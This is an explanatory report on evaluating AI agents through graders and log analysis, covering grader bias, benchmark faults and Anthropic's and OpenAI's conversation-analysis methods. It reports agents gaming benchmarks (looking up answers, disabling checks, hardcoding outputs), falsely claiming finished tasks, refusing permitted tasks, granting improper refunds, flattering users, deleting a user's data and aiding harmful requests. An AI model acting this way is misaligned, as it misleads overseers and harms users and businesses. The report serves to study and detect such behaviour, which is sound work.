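They also suggest including an "other" category. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, describe what can happen without one. Their company makes an agent that takes food and drink orders, and a language model graded its test conversations on three qualities: understanding what the customer wanted, keeping to the brand's tone, and personalisation. None of these covers putting the wrong item in the basket or failing to place a confirmed order.

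The grader often recorded such problems anyway. In 220 conversations, it wrote 114 notes about faults in the basket or the confirmation step. It marked 113 of these conversations down for brand voice, the loosest category available. The software that decided whether a conversation had passed didn't use the grader's scores, so all 220 passed. In an earlier set of 100 conversations, human reviewers had confirmed 23 defects and the automatic check had flagged nothing.

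This is one company's account of one product, and a program generated the conversations, with more difficult cases than real customers would produce. The exact rates probably won't apply elsewhere. But the cause could easily recur, because people usually write the scoring guide before they know what will go wrong.

There is less agreement about asking the grader to quote evidence. Dubois and colleagues recommend it because graders sometimes claim that a transcript contains something that isn't there. But in *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), which tests language models as detectors of misbehaviour, asking for evidence sharply increased false alarms when the transcript contained suspicious-looking text that was easy to quote. Under every style of instruction, the detectors also missed many cases of bias and of sycophancy, which seldom shows in a single sentence that a grader could quote.

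### Known biases of language-model graders

Researchers have found that graders favour some answers for bad reasons. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) lists biases based on an answer's position, length and sentiment, as well as graders' preference for their own answers. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) adds a preference for a confident tone.

| Bias | What the grader does | Remedy |
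|---|---|---|
| Position | Prefers whichever of two answers comes first, or second | Show each pair in both orders and average the results |
| Length | Gives longer answers higher marks whatever their quality | Tell the grader to penalise padding, or adjust scores for length |
| Self-preference | Prefers its own answers or those of similar models | Use a grader from a different family of models |
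| Tone | Rewards an authoritative answer even if it is wrong | Give the grader the correct answer or the relevant facts |

*When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* puts the first three at roughly 5–15%, 10–20% and 10–25%, but its table mixes reported sizes with expected ones, so the figures are a reason to check for bias but shouldn't be used to correct for it.

Graders can also be biased in different directions. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), most of the graders preferred longer answers, but Claude Sonnet 4 preferred concise ones. Applying the usual length penalty to Claude Sonnet 4's grades would have made its bias worse. Dubois and colleagues advise measuring these biases in one's own data and revalidating the whole set-up whenever the grader model changes.

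It is also sensible to use several graders and read the cases on which they disagree, but this can miss errors caused by a bias the models share, such as a tendency to rate confident answers highly even when they are wrong.

### Checking the grader against people

To validate a grader, people label some transcripts themselves and compare their labels with the grader's. They should do this without seeing the grader's verdicts. Three measures describe the result:

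- *Sensitivity* (also called recall) is the share of real cases that the grader flags.
- *Specificity* is the share of transcripts without the behaviour that the grader correctly leaves unflagged.
- *Precision* is the share of flagged transcripts that are real cases.

Checking only the transcripts the grader flagged measures its precision alone. Finding what it missed requires reading transcripts it didn't flag.

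Dubois and colleagues validated their refusal grader on 400 transcripts. It had an F1 score of 0.998, which combines precision and sensitivity into one number between 0 and 1. Both measures must therefore be at least about 0.996. The grader also chose the correct category 99.0% of the time, out of the four available.

That is nearly perfect, but a researcher on the team supplied the labels. The team considered this acceptable because refusal is fairly objective. The paper also names GPT-5 as the grader in one sentence and gives Sonnet 4's results in the next, so it isn't clear which model to use to repeat the work.

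While reviewing the results, the team noticed that some models gave up, claiming that a puzzle was unsolvable or that the computer environment was broken. They widened "indirect refusal" to include this, which is another example of criteria drift. The change is debatable, since an agent may sincerely believe that a puzzle is broken. Widening a category also means rechecking the existing human labels, because some that were correct under the old definition will now be wrong.

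Graders do worse on less clear-cut questions. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to label 16,118 records of coding agents doing something the developer didn't want. The model's labels matched the human reference 82% of the time on average, but only 72% for the cause of the problem and 64% for how much damage it did. The two human annotators also agreed with each other less often than usual on these two questions (65% and 71%). A better model may not help much if people don't agree on what counts as serious damage.

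People also miss defects. When two annotators independently read 80 of the food-ordering conversations, one found defects in 15 and the other in 9, with 8 in common. If the company had used only the second annotator's labels, a grader that correctly flagged defects that annotator had missed would have appeared to raise false alarms.

A simple program is sometimes a better grader than a language model. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) studies agents that claim to have finished a task when they haven't. When each detector could flag 10% of the transcripts, the best language-model grader found 13% of these false claims, while flagging at random would have found about 10%. A small conventional program that looked at the structure of the transcript found 72%, although half of its flags were wrong. It took about a thousandth of a second per transcript, compared with about four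 seconds for the language model.

### When the behaviour is rare

A grader that does well in validation can still be very misleading about rare behaviour. Suppose 10 out of 100,000 transcripts contain a serious failure, and the grader has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.9%.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real failures | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Other transcripts | about 100 | about 99,890 | 99,990 |
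| All transcripts | about 109 | about 99,891 | 100,000 |

The grader is right about 99.9% of transcripts, but only 9 of the 109 it flags are real failures, a precision of about 8%. Reporting every flag as a failure would overstate the number of failures elevenfold.

There is a standard correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests. Some flags come from real cases and the rest are false alarms, so

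flag rate = sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence).

Solving this for prevalence gives

prevalence = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

In the example, this is (0.00109 + 0.999 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.999 − 1) ≈ 0.0001, or 10 in 100,000, which is correct.

However, the analyst must know the specificity very precisely. If they assume 99.95% instead of 99.9%, the same flags give an estimate of about 66 in 100,000. With 99.89%, the estimate is slightly below zero. Nobody would notice differences this small in a normal validation report, and measuring them would take a very large amount of labelling. If people checked 10,000 harmless transcripts and found that the grader had wrongly flagged ten, the true specificity could still plausibly be from about 99.82% to 99.95%.

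*Counting the Uncounted* (2026), a study of pregnancy in police reports of car crashes, faces the same problem. At a prevalence of about 1 in 1,000, correcting the count for the whole collection would be meaningless. The researchers apply the correction only to reports that an earlier stage selected, 78% of which were real cases. Uncertainty about specificity matters much less for these reports, but the corrected figure can't include cases that the earlier stage missed.

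For the 100,000 transcripts, the simplest solution is for people to read all 109 that the grader flagged. They would find the 9 real failures, and the grader's specificity would no longer matter. Dividing 9 by the sensitivity of 90% gives 10, the total number of failures. Sensitivity is still hard to measure because the one missed failure is among almost 100,000 unflagged transcripts, and a random sample is very unlikely to include it. Dubois and colleagues suggest running a broader search first or using artificial examples. Artificial examples may be easier to detect than real ones, which would make the grader look more sensitive than it is.

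The correction works much better for common behaviour. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, consider a grader that accepts 90% of correct answers and rejects 70% of wrong ones. A model that is right half the time would score 60%, and one that is right 90% of the time would score 84%. The grader shrinks a 40-percentage-point difference to 24, and the correction restores it.

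The estimate also needs a margin of error that includes uncertainty from both the human labels and the test. Lee and colleagues calculate that if this grader accepted 30% of a very large set of answers, people would have to label about 200 answers to get a 95% interval less than 10 percentage points wide. Using the grader on more answers wouldn't narrow the interval, because the uncertainty comes from not knowing how often the grader is wrong.

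No correction can make up for a very poor grader. The formula divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the result becomes unstable when this number is small. With a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 50%, an error of one percentage point in the flag rate becomes ten points in the estimate. When a grader flags nothing, as in the food-ordering example, the formula gives zero or a negative number. Zhang and colleagues conclude that nothing can then be learned about the true rate without independent evidence, such as human review.

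### Analysing the results

Once a validated grader has labelled the transcripts, the analyst has a table with a row for each attempt and columns for the model, task, score and kind of refusal. Dubois and colleagues advise comparing results with a suitable baseline and reporting figures for the whole collection, using individual transcripts only as illustrations. Their example ends with a count of refusals for each model.

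Treating repeated attempts at the same task as independent can understate the uncertainty in a result. Suppose an agent attempts 40 puzzles ten times each and refuses 80 of the 400 attempts, made up of all ten attempts at each of eight puzzles. If the attempts are treated as independent, the refusal rate is 20%, plus or minus about 4 percentage points. But for estimating how often the agent would refuse other puzzles like these, the sample is only 40 puzzles, and the margin is about 12 points. Dubois and colleagues recommend hierarchical models, which are statistical models that account for such grouping.

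The analyst also has to decide what the refusals imply about the original score. Suppose the same agent solved 120 of the 400 puzzles, or 30%, and failed every time it refused. Leaving out the refusals would raise its success rate to 37.5% (120 of 320), but this assumes that it would have done equally well on the puzzles it refused. It might have solved none of them if they were the hardest, which would keep its rate at 30%, or all 80 if they were easy, which would raise it to 50%. The logs can't show which is right, because they contain no real attempt at those puzzles. Dubois and colleagues suggest running the model again wherever it refused.

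## What have evaluation logs shown that scores hid?

The Cybench agents that refused to attack looked, from their scores alone, as if they didn't know how. Kirgis and colleagues collected many other cases of misleading scores, and argue in their May 2026 paper that nobody can credibly evaluate an agent without analysing its logs.

The team examined three inferences: from a score to a real skill, from that skill to usefulness, and from the skill to safe deployment. To see how these inferences fail, they read hundreds of logs from public leaderboards, grouped the problems they noticed, and compared the groups with reports from organisations that test agents, such as METR. This method is good at showing what can go wrong, but it can't show how often, because the examples aren't a random sample.

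### Scores that were too high

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports on 21,730 agent runs across nine benchmarks. In eight cases on AssistantBench, which sets research tasks that require searching the web, an agent found the benchmark's answers online. In a talk, *A Few Insights from the Analysis of Over 2,000 AI Agent Logs*, Kirgis (2025) describes how Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a web search that returned the benchmark's dataset, then opened the page and found the answer. In another log, DeepSeek V3 had to reproduce a scientific paper's results, couldn't get the file to run, and submitted a value it had written into its code.

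The best figures on how often agents cheat come from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which searched its old transcripts for cases where agents had succeeded by cheating. Hamin and Edelman's *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* reports that agents succeeded by looking up solutions online in at least 0.3% of Cybench logs. On SWE-bench Verified, agents looked up newer versions of the code in 0.1% of logs and switched off checks in 0.2%. The rate was 4.8% on an internal benchmark that asks agents to exploit a known security flaw. Some agents instead crashed the server by flooding it.

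These are lower bounds, but a few tenths of a percentage point would hardly change anyone's view of a model. Cheating can matter more when people compare models, because some do it more than others. According to NIST, the standards agency that CAISI belongs to, three of the four Cybench cases were by GPT-5 and the other was by o3. NIST also describes an experiment in which researchers from Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic made versions of common benchmarks that a model could pass only by cheating. Some leading models cheated in most cases, and more capable models generally cheated more.

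### Scores that were too low

*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) describes a grading error that experts found when they reviewed official verdicts from τ²-Bench, a test of customer-service agents. A simulated customer cancels two flight reservations and asks what the others cost in total. Two reservations remain, at $402 and $306, so the agent replies that the total is $708. The answer key requires the reply to contain "1628", so the agent fails, even though it made every expected change to the database.

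Broken software can also lower scores. Terminal-Bench gives agents 89 tasks that they do by typing commands into a computer. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) reports that the company Z.ai repaired the environments in which the tasks run, for example by installing a program whose absence had made the agent crash. According to Z.ai, Claude Opus 4.5's score then rose from 52.4% to 57.9% with no change to the model.

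On three of the benchmarks that Kapoor and colleagues studied, agents met an obstacle such as a crashing browser or a missing file in about 40% of failed tasks. Some of those agents would have failed anyway, so the obstacles probably caused fewer than 40% of the failures.

### Skilled but not useful, or not safe

A correct score can still be a poor guide to usefulness. Kirgis and colleagues cite a METR study which found that software maintainers would have rejected about half of the code that had passed SWE-bench, often because it was hard to read or ignored the project's standards.

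Scores can also underestimate what a model can do. In another study they cite, agents' performance on cyberattack tasks kept improving as their token limit rose to 50 million, so a test with a much lower limit could miss some of what a well-funded attacker could do with the same model.

On safety, Kapoor and colleagues found agents using the wrong credit card to book flights. They point out that web benchmarks give zero both to an agent that declines to answer and to one that leaks a customer's card details. An agent can also do harm while passing a task. In a study of web agents that Kirgis and colleagues cite, agents breached the written policy in nearly 40% of successful tasks.

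In *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), the predecessor of τ²-Bench, an agent is given a policy document to follow, talks to a customer played by a language model, and uses tools to look things up and change a database. The agent passes if the database ends up exactly as it should and its messages contain any required information. The original paper warned that an agent could pass after processing a return without the customer's explicit confirmation, which the policy requires.

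Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, tried to measure how many passing runs have a fault like this. They ran three models on τ-Bench and had GPT-5 check the conversations for six kinds of fault, including breaking the policy, misstating it, and falsely claiming to have done something. GPT-5 found at least one fault in between 27% and 78% of the passing runs.

GPT-5 was one of the three models tested, so it was grading itself. The higher figure may overstate the problem, because it counts an unanswered question the same as an unauthorised refund. For a company, the number of unauthorised refunds would be more useful than the combined figure. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) leaves safety out of its overall reliability score for a similar reason. An agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe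 the other 1% would still have a high average.

### Faults in half of the airline tasks

In their own case study, Kirgis and colleagues tested 13 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on the 50 airline tasks in τ-Bench, in which customers want to book, change or cancel flights.

Their measure is *pass^5*, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of five attempts at a task. It suits customer service because an airline wants every customer with the same request to get the right result. If an agent makes *n* attempts at a task and succeeds in *c* of them, the estimate for that task is

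C(*c*, 5) / C(*n*, 5),

where C(*n*, 5) is the number of ways to choose five attempts out of *n*. The formula gives the share of those groups of five that contain only successes. For example, 10 attempts contain 252 groups of five. If 8 attempts succeeded, 56 of the groups contain only successes, so the estimate is 56/252, or 22%. The benchmark score is the average over all tasks. This is much stricter than an ordinary success rate.

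Even the best agent can't reliably pass a task whose answer key is wrong. To find such tasks, the team first looked for tasks that agents passed less than 5% of the time and tasks that better agents failed relatively often. When the key is wrong, a stronger agent may fail because it follows the policy correctly, while a weaker one may give the expected answer by chance.

The researchers used what they learned to write instructions for two graders, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each failed run, the grader checked whether the agent had followed the airline's policy and done what the customer reasonably wanted. If the agent had done both, the grader looked for a fault in the task itself. The researchers then checked every task by hand and found faults in 25 of the 50.

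| Fault | Tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The expected answer breaks the airline's policy | 9 | The agent must give a customer a travel certificate without the change or cancellation that the policy requires first |
| The simulated customer's instructions are ambiguous | 8 | They don't specify which reservation to cancel |
| The database, a tool or the grading is wrong | 8 | The tool for upgrading a cabin changes only the price |

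When the team left these tasks out, the models' average pass^5 rose from 20.8% to 40.0%.

GPT-5 flagged 35 tasks and Sonnet 4.5 flagged 33. When the researchers checked these by hand, they judged 12 of GPT-5's and 9 of Sonnet 4.5's to be sound, so relying on either model alone would have removed good tasks.

Kirgis and colleagues learned only after finishing their analysis that a team at Amazon had already found many of the same faults. The Amazon team's paper, *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025), found problems in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, and 20 of these are also on Kirgis and colleagues' list. The two teams gave the same verdict on 41 tasks (a kappa of 0.64). This is good evidence that the benchmark was badly flawed, though some individual tasks are debatable. Sonnet 4.5 also flagged all four tasks that only the Amazon team had rejected.

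### Removing tasks also changes the test

The average was 20.8% over all 50 tasks and 40.0% over the 25 sound ones, so it must have been 1.6% over the 25 that the team removed. Removing any 25 tasks with scores that low would have nearly doubled the average, even if the tasks were fair but difficult. The evidence that the removed tasks were faulty therefore comes from reading them, not from the higher average. Nor does the rise to 40.0% show that the agents would have passed 40% of the original 50 tasks if someone had fixed the faults.

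The graders also considered only failed runs, so their search favoured faults that lower scores. They would have missed an answer key that accepts a wrong answer. Faults that raise scores probably exist too. Cao and colleagues saw simulated customers behave in ways that let agents succeed by accident, and *J-tau* (2026), which describes a Japanese adaptation of the benchmark, reports a scoring flaw that inflated some models' results. The corrected average may therefore be somewhat too high.

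The mix of tasks also changes. Five of the nine policy faults involve cancellations, so the smaller test has fewer cases in which an agent must decide whether the rules allow a cancellation. The smaller test is also less precise, because with only 25 tasks, the margin of error for a model that scores 40% could be as large as 19 percentage points when predicting its performance on other tasks of the same kind.

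Cuadron and colleagues instead repaired the tasks by correcting the answers and adding missing details to the simulated customers' instructions. They then ran three models on the original and repaired versions. The results are average success rates over three runs, not pass^5.

| Model | Original airline tasks | Repaired airline tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3% | 72.1% |
| Qwen3 Thinking | 49.3% | 58.5% |
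| GPT-5 | 45.3% | 78.9% |

GPT-5 went from last place to first. An airline choosing between these models by their original scores would probably have chosen the wrong one, which is a more serious problem than a low average.

However, repairs can make a test easier as well as fairer. When a task's instructions and grading disagree, changing the instructions to state what the grading requires may give away part of the solution. *Benchmarks as Software* describes a revision of Terminal-Bench that more often changed the grading instead, to accept any correct solution, so that the task stayed as hard as its designer intended.

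### Customers who won't take no for an answer

Kirgis and colleagues then asked whether a good score on the 25 sound tasks meant an agent was ready for real customers. In 13 of these tasks, the simulated customer has instructions to press for something the policy forbids. A language model read the logs and picked out the conversations in which the agent gave in and granted an improper credit, refund or upgrade.

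Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had roughly the same pass^5, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in. Both models are old, and with only 13 tasks, a few could account for much of the difference. But an airline would care about such a difference. If 1,000 customers a month demanded a $200 refund they weren't entitled to, an agent that gave in 5% of the time would cost the airline $10,000 a month, and one that gave in 20% of the time would cost $40,000. Customers would also tell each other if the agent gave in easily.

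τ-Bench counts an improper refund as a failure because the refund changes the database. It also counts a refusal to make a permitted change as a failure, and both lower the score equally. The logs made it possible to tell the two apart without running new tests.

### Is log analysis necessary, or only very useful?

Kirgis and colleagues consider three objections. One is that the solution is simply to build better benchmarks. They agree in principle, but reply that designers can't foresee every shortcut, especially as tasks get longer and agents more capable.

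Yao and colleagues built τ-Bench carefully. They rewrote the customers' instructions after reading trial conversations, ran each retail task more than 40 times, and checked the tasks with low success rates. Cuadron and colleagues still found errors that limited scores to about 92% on the retail tasks and about 70% on the airline ones. The errors carried over into τ²-Bench, which reused both sets of tasks. Reading logs is part of how people build better benchmarks, which weakens the objection.

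Kirgis and colleagues argue that a benchmark exists to predict what an agent will do elsewhere, and that a success that depends on a quirk of the test may not happen again. An agent that copies answers from a public dataset, for instance, will be no help with a question nobody has answered yet. This is their reply to another objection, that only outcomes matter and so an agent that finds a working shortcut has shown it can do the job.

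The objection that only outcomes matter is sometimes right about what counts as skill. An agent that crashes a company's server has harmed the company, even if the agent was supposed to break in instead. But people who make this objection should also care about outcomes that the benchmark doesn't score, such as a charge to the wrong credit card.

The third objection is that log analysis has the same problems as the benchmarks, since language models do much of the reading and also make mistakes. It may also cost so much that the money would be better spent on more tests. Kirgis and colleagues reply that looking for one behaviour in a transcript is easier than carrying out a long task. They also argue that it is cheaper, because an agent reprocesses its growing transcript at every step. If each of 100 steps adds 1,000 tokens, the agent processes about 5 million tokens, while a grader reads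 the final 100,000 once. Providers often charge less for text a model has already processed, which makes the saving smaller.

Besides the computing costs, using graders takes people's time, because someone has to check their work. In the airline study, the graders wrongly flagged about a third of the tasks they picked out, and researchers had to check all 50. Checking 50,000 tasks this way would be unmanageable, so people would have to validate the grader on a sample and accept some errors.

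The argument that reading logs is necessary is strongest when the question is how an agent reached its result. Kirgis and colleagues give the example of an agent that considers deceiving its evaluators and then answers honestly. Its final answer is identical to that of an agent that never considered deception, so no improvement in scoring could distinguish the two.

For many of the other problems, log analysis is very useful but not the only option. Someone can find a wrong answer key by comparing it with the policy, and Cuadron and colleagues reviewed every task by hand. Software maintainers can judge finished code without knowing how the agent wrote it. An airline worried about pushy customers could build a test with only pushy customers. Kirgis and colleagues don't compare log analysis with these alternatives at equal cost. They also define log analysis broadly enough to include studying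 an agent's instructions and final answers, so almost any careful check of an evaluation would count.

The alternatives work best when somebody already suspects a particular problem. CAISI found little cheating on Cybench and SWE-bench Verified, which suggests that cheating did not distort those scores much, but CAISI could learn this only by searching the transcripts.

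## How are millions of real conversations analysed?

CAISI could search its transcripts freely because it had run the tests itself. Customers' conversations are harder to study because they can contain medical histories and company secrets, millions of new messages arrive every day, and there are no scores to show which conversations are worth reading. Anthropic and OpenAI have published methods in which language models do most of the reading. Anthropic's Clio sorts conversations by what people ask for. OpenAI looks for conversations in which the user's mood gets worse and tries to work out whether the model caused the change.

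### Clio, step by step

This kind of analysis of AI assistants began with Clio, which Anthropic published in December 2024. Earlier tools had sorted other kinds of text in much the same way, but Anthropic describes its paper as the first in-depth study of direct traffic on a major assistant. Researchers at Google have since built on Clio's design.

First, a small language model reads each conversation and answers fixed questions about it, such as what the user wants overall. Anthropic calls each answer a *facet*. The model has to keep each answer to two sentences and leave out names, places and other proper nouns. An ordinary program can compute simpler facets, such as the number of turns.

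Another program converts each answer into an *embedding*, a list of 768 numbers, so that answers with similar meanings get similar numbers. The *k-means* algorithm then groups the answers into *k* clusters. It starts with *k* centres, assigns each answer to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its answers, and repeats the last two steps until the clusters stop changing. Anthropic may use thousands of clusters but keeps the exact cluster counts secret, because people running networks of fake accounts could use them to work out how much activity would go unnoticed.

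A larger model then names each cluster. It receives 50 answers from inside the cluster and the 50 nearest from outside, which helps it choose a name that fits this cluster and not its neighbours. Finally, the model groups the clusters into broader categories, and repeats this until there are few enough for a person to browse.

An invented conversation with the city's benefits assistant might shrink like this:

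| Stage | What remains |
|---|---|
| Conversation | Maria Lopez, who has just moved in with her brother in a small town, asks why her June food benefit is late |
| Facet | The user asked for help with a late benefit payment |
| Cluster | Help with delayed or missing benefit payments |
| Broader category | Explain government services and paperwork |

The brother has gone by the second row, although his income may be the reason for the delay.

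Anthropic estimated that analysing 100,000 conversations would cost $48.81 at 2024 prices, or about $490 for a million. At one minute per conversation, a person would need about eight years of full-time work to read a million.

### How accurate are the categories?

Anthropic's staff read 200 conversations and judged 96% of the summaries accurate. The main fault was that summaries of long conversations sometimes left out some of the user's requests. Staff also checked 5,904 cluster assignments and found that about 3% of the conversations in each cluster didn't clearly belong there.

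To test the whole system, Anthropic had Claude write 19,476 conversations in 15 languages on 20 known topics. Clio assigned 94% of them to the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing, and accuracy was at least 92% in every language. On a similar set about harmful topics, accuracy fell to 84%. Anthropic suspects this was partly because Claude tended to avoid writing realistic harmful conversations.

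This is good evidence that Clio can identify what a conversation is about, but the test was probably easier than real use. Claude both wrote and sorted the conversations, and Anthropic supplied the 20 correct categories for the last step. When Clio created its own broad categories, most were sensible. But it put many questions about geopolitics in a category for explaining complex topics and fixing technology problems, where an analyst searching for political conversations would probably not have looked.

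The accuracy figures also apply only to topics. The original study didn't validate questions about how the model behaved or how the user felt, and Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns against citing the figures for those questions, which matter most to someone looking for a model's failures.

### What Anthropic found with it

Anthropic ran Clio on a million conversations from one week in October 2024. Willison lists the ten largest categories, led by web and mobile app development (10.4%), content creation and communication (9.2%), and academic research and writing (7.2%). Together, the ten cover about 61% of the conversations. Clio also produced thousands of smaller clusters, so how varied people's use appears depends heavily on how finely the analyst groups the conversations.

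Some uses were more common in particular languages. Japanese and Chinese conversations, for example, discussed care for elderly people more often than average.

To find failures, Anthropic had to compare the clusters with other information. It took a separate sample of 500,000 conversations and had Claude rate how concerning each one was from 1 to 5, then compared each cluster's average rating with how often the company's safety filters had flagged its conversations. The two mostly matched (a correlation of 0.71). Where they differed, the filters had wrongly flagged people who wanted help with their own CVs and players discussing the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters, and had often missed translations of sexually explicit text. In one cluster of unrestricted role-play on sensitive themes, they had flagged only 31% of conversations.

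Anthropic treated Claude's ratings as the correct answers here, so some of the apparent errors may be Claude's. A filter error also doesn't necessarily mean that the model gave a harmful reply.

Clio is particularly useful for finding misuse that nobody could recognise from a single conversation. It revealed a large cluster in which many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single request broke the rules, but staff investigated, found a network of automated accounts producing spam, and removed it. Anthropic also used Clio to look for unexpected problems after it first let Claude operate a computer and in the run-up to the 2024 US elections. Most of the election-related activity Anthropic removed was ordinary campaigning, such as writing campaign material, which its rules prohibit.

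All these discoveries depended on many similar conversations. Anthropic says Clio isn't useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse and can't prove that a behaviour is absent.

### Asking about behaviour as well as topics

Anthropic first extended the method to economics. According to Axios' *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (2025), the company took about a million conversations from seven days, kept only those about work, and planned to repeat this every six months.

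Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which outside groups from Stanford, Oxford and METR chose their own questions and each studied about 250,000 conversations from April and May. The Stanford group found that in over half of conversations people delegated tasks with real consequences, such as legal or financial ones. METR is using conversations with Claude's coding agent to estimate how much time newer models save.

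The pilot also showed that questions about behaviour can easily mislead. If a question about what Claude did wrong doesn't allow "nothing" as an answer, Claude will find a fault in every conversation. The cluster names can then exaggerate these faults. Anthropic warns that ordinary agreement may be labelled "uncritical sycophancy", and a correct answer without caveats "overconfidence". The exaggeration is partly deliberate, since the instructions for naming clusters favour names that clearly describe harm.

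Two runs on the same data also produce different clusters, so a cluster may grow from one run to the next without the behaviour becoming more common. Anthropic recommends counting with fixed categories and using the open-ended clusters to understand what those categories contain. Clio is therefore a way to find candidates for a test, much like a human reader's first notes.

Mistakes in the questions are hard to notice because nobody reads the conversations. The outside groups first tried their questions on WildChat, a public set of conversations, but some questions that worked there gave misleading categories for Claude's conversations. Anthropic removed all the results from one of the Oxford group's questions because it strongly suspected the wording was at fault.

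### Starting from the user's mood

*Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes OpenAI's method, in which graders search past ChatGPT conversations for signs that the user's mood is getting worse. When a grader finds such signs, it assesses whether ChatGPT did something wrong that could have caused the change, and quotes evidence. The graders aren't given a list of faults to look for. Models then cluster the diagnoses to find common themes.

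Conversations in which the mood worsened were about twice as likely to contain a violation of OpenAI's Model Spec. Looking in these conversations makes violations easier to find, but most violations may be elsewhere. Suppose the mood worsens in 10,000 of 100,000 conversations, and that 2% of those contain a violation, compared with 1% of the other 90,000. The first group would contain 200 violations and the second 900. Someone who read only the first group would need to read half as many conversations per violation as someone who read only the second, but would miss 82% of all violations.

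Sheahan doesn't give the actual rates, so nobody can do this calculation for ChatGPT. The ratio may also be too high if seeing a user become upset makes the grader more likely to fault the model.

The examples are better evidence for the method, because they include failures that a test of single replies would probably miss. One user asked for an Excel macro to delete certain data, but worded the request ambiguously. ChatGPT wrote code that deleted entire rows, without checking what the user meant or suggesting a backup. The user ran it and reported that all the data was gone. A grader who saw only the request and the reply might have thought the code was fine.

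In another conversation, ChatGPT ended almost every message with the same offer of further help when it could have taken the next step. It did this for eight consecutive turns, and the user eventually told it to stop. Each offer was harmless, so a grader marking one reply at a time could have passed all eight.

A third user wanted to make a girl they were interested in cry. ChatGPT helped with increasingly aggressive tactics, although some of its advice encouraged respect. The user became anxious and began to tie their own worth to whether she replied, and this distress brought the conversation to the grader's attention. But ChatGPT had broken a rule against negativity towards individuals, which in this case protects the girl. She wasn't in the conversation, so the method could not use her mood as a signal. If the tactics had pleased the user, the method would probably have missed the case.

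As a check, Sheahan compared the clusters for different models. The graders found GPT-5 less warm than GPT-4o but also less likely to say false things, which matches earlier user reports and the results of OpenAI's own tests. This shows that the method can recover known differences, but it is weaker evidence that it can find faults nobody has noticed.

When models graded a set of real and red-team conversations that human experts had labelled, GPT-5 found misbehaviour more accurately than o3, an older OpenAI model, and o3 did better than the still older o1. The stronger graders improved detection mainly by missing fewer real cases, and they also gave better ratings of severity on a scale from 0 to 7. Sheahan concludes that o1, then about a year old, wasn't capable enough for this work.

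GPT-5 had written some of the replies it graded, so it may have had an advantage or a blind spot. Problems were also more common in the set than in ordinary traffic, where false alarms matter more because real cases are rarer.

### What a mood signal misses

Flattery is the most obvious gap. Users liked the sycophantic version of GPT-4o in OpenAI's pre-release trial, and someone who hears lavish praise for a bad business plan will probably leave the conversation happier.

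The Oxford group's early results suggest that this could be a general problem. According to Anthropic, the group found that people were more positive in conversations where Claude was warm, and pushed back more where it refused or disagreed. These are correlations, so Claude's behaviour may not have caused the mood, but they suggest that a mood signal will often select conversations in which the model was right to disagree. The grader can clear the model in those cases, but conversations where flattery kept the user content never reach it.

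Harm to other people can also go unnoticed when the user welcomes it. In another of Sheahan's examples, ChatGPT first warned a user against asking someone for money, then wrote a polished request for a gift card. Such requests, combined with romance, are a common sign of a scam. Sheahan calls the catch fortunate. The grader looked at the conversation only because the user's pleas for money mentioned being in distress, and might have missed a calmer scammer.

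Users may also be satisfied because they don't know something is wrong, like a claimant given the wrong appeal deadline. Sheahan says the graders found some faults that users apparently hadn't noticed, but a conversation still needed some drop in mood to attract attention.

Reading a random sample of the remaining conversations would help show how much the signal misses. An analyst could also read conversations in which the mood improved unusually fast, since flattery should be more common there.

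OpenAI says it doesn't train models to improve the mood signal. Such training could make the signal less useful, because a model could learn to prevent disappointment by hiding its mistakes as well as by solving people's problems.

### What the analyst is allowed to see

Anthropic wants Clio's results to reveal nothing private, which includes details that could identify a person, a village of 100 people or a business with 15 staff. The first model leaves such details out of its summaries, and the second leaves them out of the cluster names. Clio drops clusters with too few accounts or conversations. Another model, the auditor, then rates each remaining description from 1 to 5 for privacy, and Clio removes those that score 1 or 2.

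In a test on 5,000 conversations, the auditor found private information in about 10% of the originals, 1.5% of the summaries and none of the cluster descriptions. But if clusters averaged 100 conversations, as Anthropic assumes in its cost estimate, there were only about 50 of them, and finding no leaks in 50 descriptions is compatible with a true rate as high as about 6%. All three figures also depend on the auditor, which was right on 98% of a separate set of 1,237 examples. Any kind of private detail that it doesn't recognise would be missing from all three.

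Minimum group sizes prevent the simplest kind of leak. If only one person asks about a rare illness, no cluster forms from which a neighbour could recognise them. But a large group can still reveal something about its members if outsiders can tell who belongs to it. Anthropic's example is learning something sensitive about members of one recognisable religious congregation.

Readers can also sometimes recover a number the system has hidden. If a report says 70 of 100 users showed low frustration and 29 showed medium frustration, the remaining user must have shown high frustration. Anthropic doesn't count this as a privacy violation unless it leads to information about an identifiable person or group.

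Larger minimums protect people better but hide more failures. If the minimum is 50 conversations per cluster and a study samples 250,000, a behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 5,000 conversations would usually be too rare to get its own cluster, so Clio would drop it or merge it with something else. Anthropic plans to raise its minimums substantially in future studies.

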